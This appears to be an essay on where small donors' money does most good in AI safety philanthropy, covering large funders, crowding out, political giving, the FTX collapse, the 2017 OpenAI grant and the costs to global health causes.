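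Only part of that $1 billion is for AI safety. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants when Zaremba, its head of resilience, described its plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme includes model safety but also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced in October that another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. The foundation funded even less AI safety work before 2026. Its $7.6 million of grants in 2024 included $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since disbanded and $950,000 for research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

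Even an approved grant can take years to spend. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Donors may not give all they intend to, but if only a tenth of the Anthropic founders' $112 billion reached charities over ten years, that would be $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Some of it would presumably go to global health and animals instead.

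### What happens to a $10,000 gift

Suppose an AI safety group is $10,000 short, and filling the gap would do 10 units of good per $1,000. A large funder is considering filling the gap, and its next-best grant would do 6 units per $1,000. If a small donor gives first, the funder keeps whatever it would have given, which is called crowding out.

| Share of the gap the funder would have covered | Gift's value if the funder makes its next-best grant | Gift's value if the freed money sits idle |
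|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 80 | 50 |
| All | 60 | 0 |

In the "half" row, $5,000 is new money for the group and produces 50 units. The other $5,000 replaces the funder's money, which then produces either 30 units elsewhere or nothing.

The middle column describes a funder that is short of money. A gift that only replaces money the funder would have given anyway then works like a donation to its general budget, which is reasonable if the donor trusts its judgement. The last column describes a funder that is short of staff, as Coefficient Giving says it is. A value of zero is too low for money that will be useful in 2029, but it may be about right for a donor who expects the decisive events in 2027.

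A donor rarely knows which row applies. Say there is a 50% chance that the funder would have covered the full amount, a 30% chance that it would have covered half of it, and a 20% chance that it would have covered none of it. The gift is then worth 74 units if the freed money goes to another grant and 35 if it sits idle. If $10,000 given to a malaria charity does 70 units of good, the AI safety gift is slightly better in the first case and half as good in the second, even though the safety group is equally effective in both.

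Sometimes a small gift attracts money from a large funder instead. If the funder has agreed to match what the group raises from others, a $10,000 gift brings in another $10,000, and together they produce 200 units. The funder's share would have produced 60 units elsewhere, so the gift adds 140. Donors can ask a charity whether it has applied to the large funders, what they said, and whether their offer depends on what other people give.

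Small gifts usually make more difference where grants are small. Based on the bulletin's 2025 totals, the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at SFF and $26,000 at Manifund. A $10,000 gift may determine whether a project that needs $26,000 goes ahead.

The limits on selling Anthropic shares give small donors another way to help. For example, a group might want to hire a researcher in January 2027 at $120,000 a year and expect to find rich donors by June. Five gifts of $10,000 would cover the salary until then. If the June money arrives, the small donors will have let the researcher start five months earlier, which is worth a lot on a two-year timeline but not much on a twenty-year one.

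### Candidates, protesters and people nobody has heard of

In September 2026 Scott Alexander told his readers that billionaires already had most of the obvious things in AI safety covered. He made an exception for partisan organisations and especially political candidates. Some of these can't take certain kinds of institutional money, so they need small donors. He didn't yet have a list of good ones.

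American law explains much of this exception. Charities may not fund candidates at all. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together. A billionaire and a dentist had the same limit, so a candidate who wanted to raise $700,000 needed at least a hundred people. (Billionaires can spend without limit through outside groups, but those groups may not coordinate with the campaign.)

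Political gifts have drawbacks too. They aren't tax-deductible, so for someone who would deduct a charitable gift at a 30% tax rate, giving $7,000 to candidates costs as much as giving $10,000 to a charity. Their usefulness also depends on when elections are held. Alexander was writing before the midterms, and the next regular congressional elections are in November 2028. For a donor who thinks 2027 will be the decisive year, the only races to fund before then are special elections and state races.

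Zvi also thinks the obvious choices are mostly funded, but he concludes instead that people should give where they have local knowledge, for instance to someone whose work they have watched closely and who doesn't fit any large funder's categories. He especially favors unconditional grants to such people, because applying for money wears them out and pushes them towards work that is easy to explain. He avoids better-known projects because of adverse selection. If a project is easy to understand and still needs money, several informed funders may have looked at it and turned it down.

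So donors need to find out why a project lacks money. A candidate's shortage is often due to the law, not the candidate's merits. Funders may never have heard of an unknown researcher. A protest group is a harder case, because a large funder may have examined it and decided that it does harm, as Mikhail Samin did with PauseAI US. Alexander also recommended getting involved with the PauseAI movement, but warned that the global and American organisations had split acrimoniously. He sided with the global one, while Michael Dickens had given most of his money to the American one.

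Alexander's advice is easier for an outsider to follow, since anyone can use a list of candidates once somebody trustworthy has written it. Zvi's advice works best for people who already know researchers. He considers organisations that pass money on to others a reasonable choice for small donors who don't want to do much research.

Zvi would object to part of the calculation above, because he tells donors not to consider only the effect of one more dollar. Suppose a charity runs an essential website and an optional conference. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, the charity does best by spending its savings on the conference and then asking for money to save the website. A charity that funded the website first gets nothing. Zvi calls insisting on being the funder of last resort "defecting", because each donor who does it leaves others to pay.

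One $10,000 donor can't change how a charity plans its budget, but a thousand donors who reason the same way can. Zvi's guide suggests a sensible compromise, in which donors pass over groups that have no use for more money without punishing groups that keep a reserve. For example, he praises the AI Futures Project highly but lists its funding need as "None Right Now".

### When one funder fails

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's largest backers, and the FTX Future Fund had made more than $100 million in grants and investments within months of opening that February. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had planned around that money had to find another funder or drop their plans.

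Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its gifts. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, later agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

FTX's collapse also changed what a small gift could do. In October 2022 a donor might reasonably have assumed that FTX would fund a promising project in full. A month later nobody was funding it, and a $10,000 gift to that project had moved from the bottom row of the table to the top. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research group Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He sees a disproportionately large role for midsize donors.

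AI safety has become somewhat less dependent on a single funder since then. Coefficient Giving's share of the bulletin's totals falls from about three-quarters in 2025 to 56% in 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares and the Anthropic donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares, so a crash in the value of AI companies would hit both of these newer sources at once, while donors with ordinary salaries outside the industry would still have their income.

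### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Large funders can also make large mistakes. People in AI safety still argue about whether Open Philanthropy made one in 2017, when it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Forbes India notes that Tuna and Moskovitz own no stake in OpenAI, so they haven't profited from its rise.

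Critics say the grant helped a company that went on to start a commercial race. It gave OpenAI the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI risk, which may have reassured safety-minded researchers who were deciding whether to join. Defenders answer that OpenAI already had rich backers, including Elon Musk, and would have gone ahead anyway, and that the grant at least put someone who cared about catastrophe on the board.

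The defenders are probably right about the money. A third of the grant, $10 million, would have covered about a fifth of the OpenAI nonprofit's $51 million in expenses in 2018. That is a substantial share, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI could very likely have managed without Open Philanthropy.

The board seat is harder to defend with hindsight. Karnofsky left in 2021. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. A board vote evidently carried less power than it seemed to in 2017, though the seat may still have improved some decisions that outsiders never heard about. If the grant did harm, it most likely did so by encouraging researchers to join, but nobody can measure how many joined because of the endorsement.

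Open Philanthropy could have spent the money elsewhere, but giving it to MIRI might not have achieved much either, since MIRI's leaders later lost confidence in their own research. Its options were uncertain, and it committed $30 million in one decision. If 3,000 people had each given $10,000 instead, they would also have made mistakes, but not all the same one.

### What other causes lose

Large funders have not generally cut global health giving to pay for AI safety, although the same money can't fund both. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. When Forbes India profiled Tuna and Moskovitz, global health had received the largest share of their giving, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium.

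A cause's share can fall while its budget rises. Suppose a funder gives $400 million to global health and $350 million to AI safety one year, then $500 million and $1 billion the next. Global health drops from 53% of the total to 33%, yet it has $100 million more to spend. It has still lost potential funding if the funder would otherwise have divided the increase evenly.

The Trump administration's cuts to the US Agency for International Development have made malaria, clean water and vitamin programmes more urgent, and no private donor has come close to replacing what the government used to spend. Growth at one funder therefore doesn't mean global health as a whole is better off.

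Other causes can also lose attention without losing money. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that charities tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". Coefficient Giving's offers could encourage this. *Funding Opportunity* (Arizona State University, 2026) advertises $10 million to $30 million from Coefficient Giving for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That work could be very useful, but if a malaria group assigns its best analyst to an application, the money counts as global health funding while the group does less about malaria. People are also leaving these causes, and 80,000 Hours no longer advertises senior global health jobs to those who might have stayed.

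The loss is easier to estimate for an individual. At GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved, moving $10,000 from its top charities to AI safety means about two or three fewer lives saved, unless another donor fills the gap. Donors who apply the crowding-out test to AI safety should also apply it to these charities, since GiveWell has a very large funder too. But that funder, Coefficient Giving, has committed a fixed sum of $1 billion and is unlikely to increase it to replace one small donor.
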